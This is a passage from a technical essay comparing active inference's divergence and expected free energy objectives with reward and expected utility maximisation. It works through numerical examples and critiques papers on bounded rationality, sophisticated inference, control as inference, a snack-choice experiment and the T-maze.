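Now take any rewards $R(x)$ and $R(y)$ whatsoever. The expected reward of $b$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_b[R] = \tfrac{1}{2} R(x) + \tfrac{1}{2} R(y),$$

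which lies between $R(x)$, the value of $a$, and $R(y)$, the value of $d$. An average can't exceed both of the numbers it averages. So no rewards on outcomes put $b$ above both $a$ and $d$, and the two objectives differ in more than notation.

The same reasoning applies to any mixture. Expected reward is linear in the outcome distribution, so if $M$ follows a distribution $P$ with probability $\alpha$ and a distribution $Q$ otherwise, the value of $M$ is the corresponding average of the values of $P$ and $Q$. For divergences, expanding the logarithms gives

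$$\alpha D(P\|C) + (1-\alpha) D(Q\|C) - D(M\|C) = \alpha D(P\|M) + (1-\alpha) D(Q\|M).$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $P$ and $Q$ differ and $\alpha$ is strictly between 0 and 1, so the mixture has a lower divergence than the average of its parts. The independence axiom of standard expected utility theory excludes this, because it requires anyone indifferent between two lotteries to be indifferent between either of them and a mixture of the two.

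If only $a$ and $d$ are available, an agent with these preferences would, at $\beta = 1$, give up some reward to toss a coin between them, because the toss reproduces $b$. If the coin picks $d$ and the agent then reconsiders, it faces the original choice and wants to toss again. To stop, it must either commit to the result or count the first toss as part of the lottery it is evaluating.

Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, call this divergence "risk" and argue that minimising it leads to risk-averse decisions. In economics, someone is risk-averse if they prefer getting the average value of a gamble for certain to taking the gamble. By that definition, the agent in the running example is risk-seeking. Getting $y$ for certain has the same expected reward and expected surprise as a gamble with an 80% chance of $x$ and a 20% chance of $z$. But the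 gamble has an entropy of 0.50, so its divergence is 0.48, compared with 0.98 for getting $y$ for certain, and the agent takes the gamble. The agent avoids outcomes that are almost impossible under $C$, but a reward maximiser also avoids them if their rewards are very low.

### Rewards that depend on the agent's own distribution

A defender of reward can reply that the proof only concerns rewards attached to outcomes. Suppose the reward may also depend on how likely the agent's action made the outcome:

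$$R_Q(o) = r(o) - \frac{1}{\beta} \log Q(o).$$

The average of $R_Q$ over $Q$ is expected reward plus the entropy bonus, so an agent that maximises this average chooses exactly as the divergence minimiser does. At $\beta = 1$, outcome $x$ is worth 1 if the agent was certain to get it and 1.69 if it had a probability of one half.

Reinforcement learning researchers have worked out a version of this reply for decisions over many steps. They describe a policy by its occupancy, meaning how often the agent visits each combination of state and action. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy, and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the possible occupancies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. Expected reward therefore always reaches its maximum at some corner. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021)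 study agents that instead minimise a convex function of the occupancy, such as its divergence from a target distribution.

Their paper contains the same kind of impossibility proof. For any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is optimal. But when the objective is to make the occupancy as spread out as possible, some problems have no optimal deterministic policy, so for those problems no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies.

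Zahavy and colleagues get round this by changing the reward in each round. One algorithm sets the rewards using the average occupancy so far, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises them. The average of the resulting policies approaches the solution of the original problem if both algorithms do well enough over time. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) uses the same method to train sets of diverse policies.

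In the running example, if the algorithm sets rewards from the slope of the objective, the reward of outcome $o$ is $\log (C(o)/\bar{Q}(o))$ plus a constant, where $\bar{Q}(o)$ is the share of rounds in which the agent has received $o$. Suppose the agent can obtain any of the three outcomes with certainty and has received each once.

1. The rewards of $x$, $y$ and $z$ are now 0.32, 0.12 and −0.68, so the agent takes $x$.
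2. With $x$ at half of the total, the rewards become −0.09, 0.40 and −0.40, and it takes $y$.
3. It then takes $x$ and $y$ once more each.
4. At this point $z$ has the highest reward, 0.16, and the agent takes $z$.

Over time, the shares approach $C$. Once they match it, all three rewards are equal, and an agent that maximised those final rewards would have no reason to prefer one outcome over another. The shares come to match $C$ because the reward changes along the way, so the final reward alone doesn't describe what the agent wants.

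Another version of the reply introduces an adversary. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that a policy which maximises reward plus an entropy term is also optimal for ordinary reward when an adversary chooses the worst rewards it can. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the reward changes available to the adversary and describes spreading probability across actions as a hedge against them.

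The running example illustrates the hedge. Suppose the adversary can pick any rewards $r'$ with $\sum_o C(o)\, e^{-r'(o)} \le 1$. It can reduce the reward of one outcome a lot or of several outcomes a little. Against $a$ it only has to lower the reward of $x$, which it can push down to −0.78. Against $b$ it has to lower the rewards of both $x$ and $y$, and the worst it can do is −0.09 for $x$ and −0.29 for $y$, an average of −0.19. These worst cases are the divergences of $a$ and $b$ with the sign reversed. An agent therefore has good reason to hedge when the rewards are uncertain in this way, but it has nothing to hedge against if it knows that $x$ is worth 1 and $y$ is worth 0.8.

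All of these replies describe the divergence minimiser as maximising a reward, but the reward for an outcome $x$ doesn't depend on $x$ alone. It also depends on how likely $x$ was, what the agent has done before, or what an adversary would do in response. These rewards refer directly to the actions' probabilities, so they don't establish the demanding kind of equivalence, which requires a translation between rewards and distributions that doesn't refer to those probabilities.

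This holds beyond the running example. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying an objective by the orderings of policies that each can produce. They prove that reward with an added regularising term, such as entropy, can express tasks that Markov rewards cannot, even though their test allows a different reward function for each environment.

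### Entropy as the price of thinking

In the objectives so far, the agent values unpredictability for its own sake. The same formula can describe an agent that values only utility but uses up resources when it deliberates. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope that would be eaten if it tried to consider every escape route before fleeing a predator. The paper's decision-maker starts with a default distribution $p_0$ over its choices and deliberates to reach another distribution, $p$.

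The cost of deliberation can be derived from three assumptions. The cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities depends only on the probability of what remains, costs add up across stages, and narrowing to a less probable set costs more. Only a positive multiple of the negative logarithm of that probability satisfies all three. For instance, narrowing eight equally likely options to one costs 3 bits, whether the agent does it at once or by halving the set three times. Similarly, compressing a gas to a fraction $p$ of its volume at constant temperature takes work proportional to $-\log p$.

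The decision-maker then maximises expected utility minus the average cost of deliberation, which is $1/\beta$ times the divergence of $p$ from the default:

$$F(p) = \mathbb{E}_p[U] - \frac{1}{\beta} D(p \,\|\, p_0).$$

To find the best $p$, define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\, e^{\beta U(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_0(x)\, e^{\beta U(x)}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $U(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)} + \log Z\right]$. When we substitute this into $F$, the terms in $p_0$ cancel:

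$$F(p) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log Z - \frac{1}{\beta} D(p \,\|\, p^*).$$

The divergence is never negative and is zero only at $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique solution and the best achievable value is $(\log Z)/\beta$. When $\beta$ is large, deliberation carries little penalty and the agent almost always chooses the best option. As $\beta$ approaches 0, its choices approach the default. If the options are the outcomes of the running example and are equally likely under the default, the value is 0.6 with no deliberation, 0.68 at $\beta = 1$ and close to 1 when $\beta$ is very large. Engineers fine-tune language models with the same formula, using the original model as $p_0$.

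If $p_0$ is uniform, $p^*$ is the preference distribution $C$, and maximising $F$ is the same as minimising the divergence from $C$. However, $p$ describes the agent's choices, not the outcomes that follow from them. This difference matters when the options have uncertain outcomes. If Ortega and Braun's agent chooses among actions $a$, $b$ and $c$ at $\beta = 1$, starting from a uniform default, it picks $a$ with probability 0.44, $b$ with 0.40 and $c$ with 0.16. It sometimes picks a worse action, but $a$ remains its most likely choice at every positive $\beta$. The divergence minimiser prefers $b$, and more computation would not change that.

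*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) supports this reading of the formula, because a planner that runs out of time looks from outside as if it were weighing utility against information cost. Gottwald and Braun consider the choice of cost function the critical point of the approach. They show that relative entropy follows if the total cost must be the same however the decision is divided into steps, but point out that such a cost depends only on the starting and final distributions. Two search methods with the same starting and final distributions therefore have the same cost, even if one takes far longer.

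### From expected utility to active inference

In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Noé Kuhn uses this objective to connect the economist's agent with active inference. For decisions in which the agent can see its state, the derivation goes as follows:

1. The agent starts with the probabilities $P(s \mid a)$ of reaching each state $s$ after action $a$. A limit on deliberation lets it move to another distribution $Q(s \mid a)$ at a cost.
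2. For each action, it maximises expected utility under $Q$ minus $1/\beta$ times the divergence of $Q$ from $P$.
3. The solution is $P^*(s \mid a) = P(s \mid a)\, e^{\beta U(s)}/Z_a$.
4. Kuhn assumes that this solution doesn't depend on the action, and treats it as a preference distribution $P^*(s)$.
5. Substituting it back gives minus the divergence of $Q$ from $P^*$, plus a constant.

From this, Kuhn concludes that the boundedly rational agent and the active inference agent behave identically in this setting.

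The argument fails at step 4. The solution contains $P(s \mid a)$, so it does depend on the action, and so does its rescaling factor $Z_a = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, e^{\beta U(s)}$. Redoing the substitution with these terms in place gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log Z_a - D\bigl(Q \,\|\, P^*(\cdot \mid a)\bigr)\right].$$

For each action, the agent can set the divergence to zero by choosing $Q = P^*(\cdot \mid a)$. The actions then differ only in $\log Z_a$, which Kuhn treats as a constant.

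In Kuhn's example, a paraglider chooses between two mountains. Climbing the lower one, 1 km high, succeeds with probability 0.6, and climbing the higher one, 1.5 km high, succeeds with probability 0.4. Failure means ending up in a chasm, with a reward of 0. Both choices have an expected reward of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.67, so the active inference agent is indifferent. An expected utility maximiser can prefer either mountain, depending on its utility function. If utility is the square root of height, the lower mountain is worth 0.60 and the higher one 0.49. If utility is the square of height, they are worth 0.60 and 0.90. Kuhn uses the case to argue that a suitable utility function can make an agent more careful than active inference does.

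Now give Kuhn's boundedly rational agent a utility equal to height, with $\beta = 1$. Its values for the two mountains are

$$\log(0.6\,e + 0.4) \approx 0.71 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log(0.4\,e^{1.5} + 0.6) \approx 0.87,$$

so it strictly prefers the higher, riskier mountain, while the active inference agent is indifferent. In the running example, this agent values $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 0.90 and so chooses $a$, where the divergence minimiser chooses $b$.

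The preference for the riskier mountain comes from step 1. A paraglider who thinks harder can choose a better mountain, but thinking doesn't change the odds on the path. Replacing $P(s \mid a)$ with a distribution that favours good states means being optimistic about those odds. Ortega and Braun interpret the formula this way when it describes beliefs about the environment, with a positive $\beta$ for an optimistic observer and a negative $\beta$ for a pessimistic one. At $\beta = -1$ the values are 0.48 and 0.37, and the paraglider prefers the lower mountain.

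The derivation does work if we measure the information cost for every action from the same reference distribution over states. $Z$ is then a true constant, and the agent minimises the divergence of its action's actual outcome distribution from a single $P^*$. But the information cost no longer has much to do with deliberation. With a uniform reference, it is 1.10 nats for $a$ in the running example and 0.41 for $b$, because $b$'s outcome is more varied. It isn't obvious why choosing a reliable action should take more thought than choosing an unreliable one.

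Kuhn also states that the two agents behave alike only if the utility is a positive multiple of the reward plus a constant. This condition isn't sufficient, because doubling the utility can move the divergence minimiser from $b$ to $a$.

### A test with snacks

The entropy bonus changes choices, so an experiment can look for it. In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) tested 20 students at the University of Salzburg, who agreed not to eat for at least three and a half hours beforehand. Each student rated 18 snacks, and the experimenters kept the six in the middle of the ranking to avoid a clear favourite. In each of 300 trials, the student chose between two lotteries, each offering one to four different snacks with equal probability. At the end, the experimenters randomly picked one of the student's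 chosen lotteries and gave the student a snack from it. In half the trials, the two lotteries had similar expected utilities but different numbers of snacks.

A regression predicted each student's choices from differences in expected utility, risk (the variance of the utilities) and entropy. The coefficient on entropy was positive for 16 of the 20 students, and statistically significant for 14 of them. But it was significantly negative for three students, meaning they avoided entropy, which a divergence minimiser would not do.

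Schwartenbeck and colleagues then fitted two models of the decision process, one that minimises divergence and one without the entropy term. They scored each by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. In their version, a score closer to zero is better. They either estimated each student's precision, which sets how consistently choices follow the model's values, or fixed it at the same value for everyone.

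| Model | Total score, precision estimated | Total score, precision fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | −4,680 | −5,171 |
| Expected utility only | −4,957 | −5,167 |

With estimated precision, the divergence model did better for 15 of the 20 students, though for two of them by less than one point. One student accounts for 182 of the 276 points between the two models' totals. Schwartenbeck and colleagues' own comparison, which uses a method less sensitive to outliers, also favours the divergence model. With fixed precision, the two models' totals are almost equal.

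They also selected the trials in which the fitted divergence model gave one option a probability of at least 70% and the fitted utility model gave it at most 55%. Students chose that option 75% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they selected the trials using models fitted to the same students' choices.

In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of one to four colours and then saw a square in one of the colours from their set. They too favoured the larger sets. Schwartenbeck and colleagues think this preference falls outside the domain of utility because the colours had no explicit value. But someone can find a varied display more pleasant, and economists would count that pleasure as utility.

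In both experiments, every item in an option was equally likely, so entropy always rose with the number of items. A preference for options with more items would therefore produce the same choices. It also isn't clear that the students were "keeping their options open", as Schwartenbeck and colleagues put it, because once a student had chosen a lottery, the outcome was random.

Even if people do value entropy, the result doesn't favour beliefs over utilities. Economists have discussed the pleasure of gambling itself since at least 1944, when von Neumann and Morgenstern mentioned it. In 1976, J. R. Meginniss added an entropy term to expected utility to represent this pleasure, and *On the Utility of Gambling* extends that work. *Utility of gambling II* (Luce, Ng and colleagues, 2008) derives a weighted utility plus an entropy term from assumptions about how people treat gambles, and uses it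 to account for the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that expected utility theory can't explain.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility model could include entropy. They argue that surprise minimisation requires the entropy term, whereas a utility theorist adds it ad hoc. This is a fair objection to adding the term after seeing the data, but Luce and colleagues derived theirs seven years before the experiment. Active inference also does not fix the size of the term. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, an earlier theoretical paper, describes the relative weight of utility and entropy as dependent on context and prior beliefs.

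Nobody appears to have repeated the snack experiment. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* cites it as showing that surprise minimisation explains choices better than utility maximisation, but adds no new data. The paper also describes surprise minimisation as an extension of utility maximisation. *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* reports that people seek entropy, but in that paper entropy measures how much people vary their strategy from trial to trial, not how uncertain a lottery's result is.

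A better test would use unequal probabilities. Four snacks with probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% have an entropy of 0.17 nats, while two equally likely snacks have 0.69. People should prefer the two snacks if they value entropy and the four if they value having more options. Such a test could show whether people value entropy, but it couldn't distinguish a divergence minimiser from a utility maximiser with the same entropy term, because both would make the same choices.

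## Decisions over time and with partial observation

In the examples so far, the agent makes one choice and sees the result. Real agents usually choose again and again, and they often can't see which state they are in. Active inference handles both complications with a quantity called expected free energy. Whether minimising it also maximises reward depends partly on how the agent plans.

An active inference agent has two jobs, perception and planning. In perception, it has already received an observation $o$ and needs a distribution $q(s)$ over the hidden states $s$ that could have produced it. It chooses $q$ to minimise the variational free energy,

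$$F = D\bigl(q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\bigr) - \log P(o).$$

The divergence is never negative, so $F$ is at least the surprise of the observation under the agent's model. The agent can't change the observation, so the best it can do is bring $q$ as close as possible to the correct Bayesian belief.

Planning concerns observations that haven't happened yet. For a plan $\pi$, meaning a fixed sequence of actions, the expected free energy is

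$$G(\pi) = D\bigl(Q(s \mid \pi)\,\|\,C(s)\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\bigl[H(P(o \mid s))\bigr].$$

The first term, called risk, is the divergence of the predicted states from the preferred ones. The second, called ambiguity, is the average entropy of the observations that those states produce. If the agent can see its state, ambiguity is zero and only risk remains.

Variational free energy is used to score beliefs against a model of the world, whereas expected free energy is used to score plans against preferences. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) object in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that active inference papers often write $P(o)$ both for the probability of an observation under the model and for how much the agent prefers it.

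### Large values of β

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa and colleagues ask when an agent that minimises $G$ also maximises reward. They assume finitely many states and actions, a fixed last step $T$, and an agent that knows the rewards and the transition probabilities. $C$ gives each trajectory a probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the trajectory's total reward. They prove that as $\beta$ goes to infinity, any plan that minimises $G$ also maximises expected reward. If several plans maximise expected reward, the agent picks one with the highest entropy.

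The proof is easiest to follow for an agent that sees its state. Minimising the divergence is then the same as maximising $\mathbb{E}[R] + H/\beta$. With $n$ states and $T$ steps there are $n^T$ trajectories, so the entropy of a plan is at most $T \log n$. If one plan has a higher expected reward than another by $\Delta$, it must win once

$$\beta > \frac{T \log n}{\Delta}.$$

There are finitely many plans, so some $\beta$ is large enough for all of them. In the running example, with one step, three outcomes and a gap of 0.1 between $a$ and $b$, the formula guarantees that the agent chooses $a$ when $\beta$ is above 10.99. The agent actually switches to $a$ at 6.93, because $b$ has only two possible outcomes. Partial observation adds the ambiguity term, which is also bounded, so the same argument works as long as the agent infers its state exactly.

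The agent has to find the best plan at each finite $\beta$ before we let $\beta$ grow, because under the limiting $C$ any plan that might fall short has an infinite divergence, as $b$ and $c$ did in the running example. This is weaker than a fixed translation that works in every problem, because under the bound a smaller $\Delta$ requires a larger $\beta$, so no single finite $\beta$ works for all problems.

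### Why adding up plans fails

A plan fixes every action in advance. An agent can react to what happens if it instead follows a rule that assigns an action to each state. A rule is Bellman optimal if no other rule has a higher expected future reward from any state at any time. Backward induction finds such a rule by working out the best last action in every state, then the best second-to-last action given those, and so on back to the present. Da Costa and colleagues trace the method to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on chess.

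The standard active inference scheme instead gives every plan a weight of $e^{-G}$, adds up the weights of all the plans that begin with the same action, and takes the action with the largest total. Da Costa and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ goes to infinity, this scheme is Bellman optimal for a horizon of one, where each plan is a single action and there is nothing to add up. It can fail to be Bellman optimal for longer horizons.

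At a finite $\beta$ it can fail even if nothing is left to chance. Suppose the agent moves twice. If it first goes left, its second move leads to $x$ (reward 1) or $z$ (reward 0), as it chooses. If it first goes right, either second move leads to $y$ (reward 0.8). At $\beta = 1$ the weights, leaving out a common factor, are

$$\text{left: } e^{1} + e^{0} \approx 3.72, \qquad \text{right: } e^{0.8} + e^{0.8} \approx 4.45.$$

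Under the standard scheme, the agent goes right, even though it could have got $x$ by going left. The scheme counts $y$ twice in favour of going right because two plans lead there. An agent using backward induction compares only the best continuation on each side, worth 1 on the left and 0.8 on the right, so it goes left. When $\beta$ is above about 3.3, the agent also goes left under the standard scheme, because the best plan then outweighs the rest.

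A larger $\beta$ doesn't help if the agent needs to react to chance. Suppose that going left takes the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability, and that it can see which room it is in. In one room, the left door leads to $x$ and the right door to $z$, and in the other room the doors are swapped. Going right still leads to $y$. An agent that looks before choosing a door always gets $x$, so going left is worth 1. But any fixed plan that starts with going left leads to the wrong door half the time, so it is worth only 0.5. As $\beta$ grows, an agent using the standard scheme therefore goes right and gets only 0.8.

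It gets this problem right at $\beta = 1$. Each plan that goes left has two equally likely trajectories, so the entropy bonus doubles its weight. The totals are 6.59 for left and 4.45 for right. The agent switches to the worse action when $\beta$ exceeds 2.31, even though a higher $\beta$ brings it closer to maximising reward alone.

In the limit, the standard scheme takes the first step of the best fixed plan. This is good enough if transitions are certain and the agent knows its state, because the agent will learn nothing new that a rule could use to choose better actions.

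### The recursive scheme

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, score an action on the assumption that the agent will choose well afterwards. With visible states, the score is

$$G(a \mid s) = D\bigl(Q(s' \mid a, s)\,\|\,C(s')\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[\min_{a'} G(a' \mid s')\Bigr],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the next action. At the last step the second term is absent. In the example with the two rooms, the agent first works out which door it would take in each room. Leaving out constants and reversing the sign, going left then scores $\beta + \log 2$ and going right scores $0.8\beta$, so the agent goes left at every $\beta$.

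Da Costa and colleagues prove that this scheme is Bellman optimal for any finite horizon as $\beta$ goes to infinity. The proof works by induction backwards from the last step, which their result for single choices covers. If all the later choices maximise reward, the same argument applies to the choice before them. As before, entropy breaks ties, so among equally rewarding actions the agent prefers the one with the least predictable future.

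This shows that the recursive scheme can match backward induction if the designer makes $\beta$ large enough. At moderate values, the entropy bonus still affects its choices, as it did in the running example.

Da Costa and colleagues also say their results make it clear that the recursive scheme will "vastly outperform" the standard one in most reward-maximising tasks. This doesn't follow from the theorems, which don't establish how often tasks need an agent to react to chance, or how much reward it loses by not reacting. The theorems also assume exact inference, which the scheme of Friston and colleagues generally doesn't carry out.

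Planning of this kind takes a lot of computation. With four actions and ten steps there are over a million plans, and a rule has to cover every state that could come up along the way. Friston and colleagues reduce the work by ignoring paths that are unlikely enough. Another common shortcut, which Da Costa and colleagues describe for the standard scheme, scores each time step separately and adds up the divergences. This can exaggerate the entropy bonus. Suppose an agent can spend ten steps in $x$, or toss a coin once and spend all ten steps in either $x$ or $y$. At $\beta = 1$ the first plan scores 10. The second has an expected reward of 9 and an entropy of 0.69, so it scores 9.69 and the agent should choose $x$. But the shortcut counts the same toss at all ten steps, which raises the bonus to 6.93, so the agent chooses to toss the coin.

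### The optimality variable

Control as inference also turns planning into probabilistic inference. As in Shachter and Peot's method, the agent supposes that an imaginary event has happened and infers which action it probably took. Here the event is called the optimality variable, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of the reward instead of being a linear rescaling of it.

With equal prior probabilities for the actions, the most probable action is the one with the highest score

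$$\log \sum_o Q(o \mid a)\, e^{\beta r(o)}.$$

If each action has a certain outcome, the score is just $\beta r$ and the agent maximises reward. If outcomes depend on chance, it can go wrong. At $\beta = 1$, a sure reward of 1 scores 1. An even gamble between 0 and 1.8 has an expected reward of only 0.9, but it scores

$$\log \frac{1 + e^{1.8}}{2} \approx 1.26,$$

so the agent gambles.

The agent's mistake is to infer its luck from the event along with its action. If the event happened, the action was probably good, but the agent was probably lucky too. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the gamble paid off, given the event, is $e^{1.8}/(1 + e^{1.8})$, or about 0.86. This is a correct inference about a past success, but an agent that uses it to choose what to do next is treating the odds as though it could improve them. Kuhn's boundedly rational paraglider preferred the riskier mountain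 for the same reason.

An active inference agent with visible outcomes also takes this gamble at $\beta = 1$, but it does so because of its entropy bonus. Raising $\beta$ above 6.93 shrinks the bonus enough that the agent takes the sure reward. With the optimality variable, raising $\beta$ makes the gamble more attractive. The gamble's score divided by $\beta$ rises to 1.66 at $\beta = 5$ and approaches 1.8 as $\beta$ grows, so in the limit the agent judges each action by its best possible outcome.

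The standard repair, which Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, is to let inference change the probabilities of the agent's actions but not the odds in the environment. The agent chooses a distribution $q(a)$ over actions and keeps $Q(o \mid a)$ as it is. With equal prior probabilities for the actions, it then maximises

$$\sum_a q(a)\, \mathbb{E}_a[r] + \frac{1}{\beta} H(q).$$

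The sure reward now scores 1 and the gamble 0.9. At $\beta = 1$ the agent takes the sure reward with probability 0.52 and the gamble with probability 0.48.

This is Ortega and Braun's objective with a uniform default, so it uses the entropy of the agent's actions, whereas active inference uses the entropy of the resulting states. Da Costa and colleagues write that, "loosely speaking", methods of this kind minimise the risk term of expected free energy. But these methods and active inference can lead to different choices even when there is no ambiguity, as they did in the running example.

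Over several steps, the bonus for random actions can make the agent prefer a move because of the choices that follow it. In the example where both moves after going right lead to $y$, the repaired agent at $\beta = 1$ values going right at 1.49, because it can then choose at random between two equally good moves. It values going left at 1.31, so it goes right more often than left. The standard active inference scheme also favoured going right, but here the preference comes from the objective rather than from how the agent adds up its plans.

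### Low surprise and falling surprise

An agent could also get its reward from a *fall* in surprise. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) models animals this way. In the model, an animal's body has an ideal internal state, its "drive" is the distance from that state, and reward is the reduction in drive. Food therefore rewards a hungry animal but not one that has just eaten.

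Surprise under a fixed $C$ can serve as the drive. For example, suppose $C$ is a bell curve over body temperature, centred on 37°C with a standard deviation of one degree. Up to a constant, surprise is then half the squared deviation from 37°C, so it is 4.5 at 40°C, 0.5 at 38°C and 0 at 37°C. Cooling from 40°C to 38°C reduces surprise by 4, so the reward is 4.

Let $S_t$ be the surprise of the state at time $t$, and let the agent discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step. Its total discounted reward is

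$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (S_t - S_{t+1}).$$

Each later surprise appears in this sum twice. $S_1$, for instance, appears with a minus sign in the first term and with a weight of $\gamma$ in the second. In general, $S_t$ has a total weight of $\gamma^t - \gamma^{t-1} = -(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$. If surprise is bounded, collecting the terms gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (S_t - S_{t+1}) = S_0 - (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} S_t.$$

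The agent can't change its starting surprise $S_0$, and $1 - \gamma$ is positive, so maximising discounted reductions in surprise is the same as minimising discounted surprise. The equation holds on every path, so it also holds on average when outcomes are uncertain. Keramati and Gutkin prove the corresponding result for their drive.

Without discounting, the two objectives come apart. Over $T$ steps, everything between the first and last surprise cancels:

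$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (S_t - S_{t+1}) = S_0 - S_T.$$

Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the end state. A patient who cools from 40°C to 37°C in the first hour and one who stays at 40°C until the last hour both earn 4.5, though the second has been ill all day. An agent rewarded for low surprise at each step would prefer to cool at once. Discounting restores that preference, since at $\gamma = 0.9$ cooling at once earns 4.5 and cooling five steps later earns 2.66.

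Such an agent gains nothing by making itself ill in order to recover, provided increases in surprise count as negative rewards. Heating up from 37°C to 40°C and cooling down again gives a total reward of $-4.5 + 0.9 \times 4.5 = -0.45$, or zero without discounting. If the designer rewarded falls in surprise but ignored rises, each cycle would give a reward of 4.05.

The exact form of the reward matters too. If each reward were $S_t - \gamma S_{t+1}$, the infinite sum would be $S_0$ whatever the agent did, so the agent would be indifferent between all courses of action. Reinforcement learning researchers add rewards of this form to speed up training without changing which behaviour is best.

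### When does expected free energy reward looking?

If the agent can't see its state, it may want to find out. Many presentations of active inference state preferences over observations, which gives a different version of expected free energy:

$$G_o(\pi) = D\bigl(Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,C(o)\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\bigl[H(P(o \mid s))\bigr].$$

Writing the divergence as expected surprise minus entropy turns this into

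$$G_o(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log C(o)]}_{\text{expected surprise}} - \underbrace{\Bigl(H(Q(o \mid \pi)) - \mathbb{E}[H(P(o \mid s))]\Bigr)}_{\text{information gain}}.$$

The information gain is how far, on average, the observation will shift the agent's beliefs about its state. If the agent sees its state directly, the gain equals the entropy of the predicted states, so the entropy bonus is a special case of an information-gain bonus.

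The version with preferences over states doesn't reward information in the same way. Suppose a screen hides a lamp that is red or blue with equal probability. If the agent looks behind the screen, it sees the colour, and if it doesn't, it sees only the blank screen. Neither observation is ambiguous, because the state determines exactly what the agent sees. Looking doesn't change the lamp either, so with equal preferences for looking and not looking, $G$ is the same for both. But $G_o$ is $\log 2$ lower for looking, because the agent learns the colour. Da Costa and colleagues use preferences over states, and say that when plans tie on reward, their agent picks observations that are maximally informative about states. The lamp is a counterexample, because the blank screen is unambiguous but the agent learns nothing about the colour from it.

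With $G_o$, the agent will give up reward to look even if the colour never matters to it. If the colours and the blank screen are equally rewarding, the bonus for looking at $\beta = 1$ is worth 0.69 units of reward, whereas a reward maximiser would give up nothing to look. Friston and colleagues present this as an advantage of active inference, because it makes an agent seek information beyond what its task requires.

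### The T-maze

A more common claim is that expected-utility agents don't seek information even when they need it. The usual example is a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1 in one arm and a punishment of −1 in the other. The agent doesn't know which arm has the reward, but a cue at the bottom of the maze shows where it is. The agent has two moves and can't leave an arm once it has entered.

Friston and colleagues describe a version of this game as designed to confound agents that follow Bayesian decision theory, because "the expected payoff is the same for every sequence of moves". *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* quotes a 2022 chapter in which Sajid, Da Costa, Parr and Friston write that an expected-utility agent "does not care about the information inferred" and is indifferent between visiting the cue and staying where it is.

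In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn replies by writing the choice as two lotteries. Going straight to an arm gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its expected utility is 0. Going to the cue and then to the correct arm gives 1 for certain. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore visits the cue first.

Both calculations are right, but Friston and colleagues evaluate fixed sequences of actions, while Kuhn evaluates rules that let an action depend on what the agent has observed. "Cue, then left" and "cue, then right" are both worth 0, so every fixed sequence does have the same payoff. "Cue, then whichever arm it shows" is a rule, because the second move depends on the cue. Economists and statisticians normally let the agent choose such a rule, just as the walker in Wald's theory could dress according to the forecast. Kuhn's reply is therefore correct about expected utility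 as its users understand it.

We can see why a reward maximiser values information by treating its belief as the state. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to the reward being on the left. With one move remaining, the better arm is worth $|2p - 1|$, which is 0 at $p = 1/2$ and 1 if the agent is certain. The cue moves the belief from 1/2 to 0 or 1, so it is worth 1. If the cue were right only 80% of the time, it would move the belief to 0.2 or 0.8 and be worth 0.6. It would provide 0.19 nats of information, 28% of what a perfect cue provides, so a cue's value to a reward maximiser isn't proportional to the cue's information gain.

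Friston and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that some reward maximisers plan this way. They write that their recursive scheme recovers Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning in the limit of large $\beta$, and that both take into account how the agent's beliefs will change. The standard active inference agent can do worse. Suppose visiting the cue reduces reward by 0.1. The best fixed plan is to go straight to an arm, because the plans that visit the cue are worth −0.1. As $\beta$ grows, this penalty gets more weight but the information bonus doesn't, so the standard agent ends up ignoring the cue. An expected-utility agent that chooses a rule visits the cue, losing 0.1 and gaining 1.

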